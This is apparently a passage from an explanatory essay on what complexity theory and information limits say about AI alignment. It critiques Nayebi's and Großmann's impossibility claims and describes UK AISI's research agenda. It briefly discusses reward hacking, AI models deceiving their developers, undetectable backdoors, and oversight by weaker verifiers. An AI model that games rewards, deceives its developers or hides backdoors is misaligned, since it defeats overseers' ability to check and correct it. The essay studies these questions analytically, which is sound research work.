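A simpler case shows why more computing power doesn't help. Suppose a user would score some outcome between 0 and 1, and her assistant has no idea where. To be sure of getting within 0.01 of her score, the assistant needs at least 50 different estimates to choose from. Five yes/no answers from her can distinguish only 32 cases, so the assistant needs at least six answers. A faster computer wouldn't lower that number, because the assistant can't calculate the missing information about her score. For 1,000 unrelated outcomes, she would have to supply more than 5,600 bits.

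This kind of limit holds for finite systems and needs no conjecture, but the numbers are modest. With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, Nayebi's formula gives about 66 million bits (8 megabytes), times an unknown constant. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but the number of bits grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. The conclusion therefore requires an astronomical number of objectives, such as one for every state of a world described by 300 yes/no facts.

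A stronger bound replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. If 40 yes/no facts describe the world, D is about 10¹², and with ν = 0.1 two agents would need about 440 billion bits to agree on a single objective. But this bound covers only protocols in which the agents first build a common prior in a particular way, and in which no single bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by more than a constant factor. If both agents know that the 40 facts are independent, they can instead compare 40 probabilities.

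Nayebi's agents are perfectly rational, send honest messages over perfect channels, and know what the others can distinguish. Nayebi argues that if agreement is difficult even then, it can only be more difficult in practice. This argument has the same gap as the one about Dr. Ingenia, the imaginary engineer who had to learn human behaviour under ideal conditions. The agents are ideal, but their objectives and priors are worst cases constructed for the proof. In practice, a language model trained on human writing starts with a lot of information about what people want, and someone's opinion of one outcome usually reveals something about her opinion of others.

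The paper also supplies algorithms that reach agreement. The agents pass their current estimates around, and each surprising estimate lets someone rule out some states. After a number of messages proportional to N²D, they can construct a common prior for a task, and from there they follow a protocol that Scott Aaronson published in 2005. The total is at most proportional to

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two agents, one task, 1,000 states and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.3 million messages, ignoring the constant. The same bound holds if the agents send only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers.

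Agents with limited computing power have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, and the bounds become far worse. For two agents with a common prior and very loose tolerances, Nayebi calculates an operation count that is about 19 trillion digits long. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it doesn't show that agreement takes that long. Nayebi also proves a lower bound for all sampling protocols of this type. If two agents disagree only about something that happens once in a billion samples, they need about a billion samples to notice.

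Nayebi infers from this that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that systems will always find ways to score well without doing what people want. The theorem shows only that sampling leaves rare states unchecked, and a system may still behave well in those states. The bound also doesn't cover methods that analyse a system's weights, as the Alignment Research Center hopes to do.

The practical advice is sounder. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating oversight on the most dangerous states. The goals for keeping an off switch working, described in the section on planning, are one such set and come from Nayebi's follow-up paper.

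### Logical independence

A statement is independent of a set of axioms if the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed, in work completed in 1963, that the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can't settle it. Independence has one advantage over the other grounds for giving up, which is that it can apply to a single question, whereas hardness and undecidability are properties of infinite families of questions.

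Logicians have rarely shown independence for a question of practical interest, partly because questions about the behaviour of a finite system can't be independent. If a network takes 300 yes/no inputs, a complete list of its outputs proves or refutes any claim about which outputs it can produce. The list would have 2³⁰⁰ entries, so the obstacle is again the amount of computation.

If the claim that a program with unlimited memory never produces a forbidden output is false, a record of the run that produces the output refutes it. So if the axioms can't refute the claim, it must be true. A proof that the claim is independent of the axioms would therefore show that the program is safe.

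Some programs do have this property. If the standard axioms are consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in them will never find one, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this can't be proved from those axioms. Gumbau Mezquita is therefore right that some safe systems have no proof of safety in a given set of axioms. Nobody has a reason to build an AI system of that kind, though, and a developer who can't prove one design safe can try another.

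In 2019, Shai Ben-David and colleagues described the closest case in machine learning, a task whose learnability depends on the continuum hypothesis. The task is to choose, from random samples, a finite set of points that captures nearly as much probability as any finite set could. The independence disappears if the data can take only finitely many values, as they must on any computer. In alignment, the best candidate is the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which the Alignment Research Center suspects is unprovable if true. It also concerns an infinite family, Boolean circuits of every size.

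### What conditional hardness offers

| Ground for giving up | Applies to finite systems | Unproved assumption | Shows how much help would suffice | Points to a solvable variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional hardness | Yes, as a rate of growth | A conjecture such as P ≠ NP | Often | Often |
| Undecidability | No | None | No | Only by restricting the programs |
| Limits of information | Yes | None | Yes, in bits | Yes, with fewer or related objectives |
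| Logical independence | No | Consistency of the axioms | Yes, a further axiom | Rarely |

Conditional hardness requires the most substantial assumption, but that assumption is explicit. If ETH were refuted, researchers could identify the results that relied on it and check which still had support. An argument from Rice's theorem also depends on an assumption that may be false, that the system to be checked could be any program at all. People who cite the theorem often leave this unstated.

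A problem's complexity class also indicates what help would be enough to check an answer. A yes-answer in NP can be checked with a proposed solution, and any claim in PSPACE by questioning a helper. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, such as finding the smallest set of features that explains a network's decision, checking a proposed solution may itself be intractable.

Hardness proofs and the algorithms that accompany them also show which cases are easier. Verification is easy when few ReLU nodes are undecided, explaining a vote among decision trees gets easier when there are few trees, and Bayesian inference is efficient when the network of influences has small treewidth. A developer can measure each of these quantities and try to keep it small, but undecidability theorems provide no comparable quantity.

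Limits of information do better on all four tests, but they apply to fewer questions. They matter when the answer depends on something only people know. They give no reason to expect difficulty when a developer can read a model's weights and those weights contain all the relevant facts. Conditional hardness is therefore the most realistic of the four grounds for questions about what a particular kind of system will do, though a count of the missing bits is often more informative for questions about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about values and biases describes an extreme case, in which no amount of observed behaviour would be enough to tell the two apart without further assumptions.

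Unconditional hardness would be better than conditional hardness, since it has the same advantages and needs no conjecture. Planning for a team whose members see different things is unconditionally hard, but theorists have proved this for few of the problems that matter in alignment. Some of those proofs, such as the ones about transformers, depend on inputs of unlimited length.

### Questions that nobody has stated formally

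Proving a problem hard by reduction requires translating formulas into instances of it, which is possible only if a precise rule determines the right answer for every instance. Such a rule exists for "Is this number prime?" but not for "Would this model deceive its developers if it expected to get away with it?" Until someone defines deception and expectation for arbitrary networks, no theorem can show that the second question is intractable, or that it is easy.

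Any proposed definition may also miss what people cared about, and a slightly different one can change the verdict, as with local and global explanations of decision trees.

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats finding the right formal questions as part of the research. The team sketches safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, and looks for gaps in them. It expects many of these gaps to become well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science. If so, researchers will get hardness results only after doing much of the conceptual work, which limits how early they can learn from those results that a question is intractable.

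People also tend to treat evidence that a method is intractable as evidence that the goal is. The goal is a system that is both safe and useful. Certifying arbitrary networks, computing an exact posterior over human values and finding the smallest network circuit are methods that might help reach it. Showing that the goal itself is intractable would require a proof that no efficient process, including any form of training, can produce such a system. Yao's and Agarwal's theorems don't prove this, because they concern verifiers that must be right about every system in a large class.

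### A case built from many hardness results

The November 2026 paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* is an example of how a collection of such verdicts can seem to prove more than it does. Großmann argues that alignment has no stable definition, that any concrete version someone specifies is not solvable, and that solving alignment would not make society safe. The second claim rests partly on results from complexity theory that checking a system against a temporal logic specification is PSPACE-complete, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, that verifying certain transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, and that verifying general programs is undecidable.

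These results concern different kinds of system, so they don't combine into a larger obstacle. Only the least severe of the results on neural networks applies to a deployed model with a limited context and finite precision (see the section on verification).

The first item on the list is also one of verification's great successes. Temporal logic expresses requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer", and engineers have used it to check hardware designs for decades. The standard method takes time exponential in the length of the requirement but only proportional to the number of states in the system. Checking a ten-symbol requirement against a system with a million states takes about a billion steps. Some systems have far too many states for this method, but PSPACE-completeness alone would have been a poor reason not to attempt verification.

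Großmann defends worst-case analysis as appropriate for general guarantees, which have to hold in rare and difficult situations. But a guarantee about one system has to cover the worst input to that system, whereas hardness theorems like Yao's are about the worst *system* a verifier might receive.

One of the paper's examples conflicts with its second claim. Großmann mentions restricting an agent to approved actions as a narrow target that someone could specify explicitly. A filter that checks each action against the approved list achieves this target exactly, whatever model is inside. Elsewhere Großmann is more careful, granting that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions and concluding that general guarantees "remain unavailable", which is a much weaker claim than the title.

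The better arguments in the paper don't depend on complexity theory and would hold even if P equalled NP. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails a thousand times a day. A proof of safety depends on a model of the world, which may leave out whatever goes wrong. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal to combine a world model, a specification and a verifier, has this limitation even if the verifier works perfectly. These are good reasons to monitor systems after deployment and to make institutions more resilient, as Großmann recommends.

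### How the Alignment Project uses complexity theory

UK AISI takes a different approach to the same body of theory. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund backed by governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and total funding reached £27 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

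Complexity theory is one of the fields in which the project has set out open problems. Its complexity agenda covers when methods of supervising AI have good equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can be. The agenda's writers want both impossibility proofs and better algorithms. For example, they suspect that the exponential-time step in the proof for prover-estimator debate is unavoidable, and invite researchers to prove it or find a counterexample. They also ask for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time algorithm would be enough.

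They treat known hardness results in the same way. Exact Bayesian inference takes exponential time in general, so they suggest a weaker standard for oversight methods based on it: an agent's outputs need only be indistinguishable from those of the correct posterior. Cryptographic proofs that some backdoors are undetectable require large Boolean circuits, so they ask whether detection becomes possible if a model is a small circuit that calls on simpler learned functions. They would welcome even a "galactic" algorithm for estimating the probability of rare failures, one that is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice, like the algorithms that refuted ETH.

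The agenda also includes finding problems on which a weak verifier provably can't guarantee safety by questioning a stronger prover. These problems must correspond to tasks people want AI systems to do, a condition that few impossibility results about alignment have met so far.
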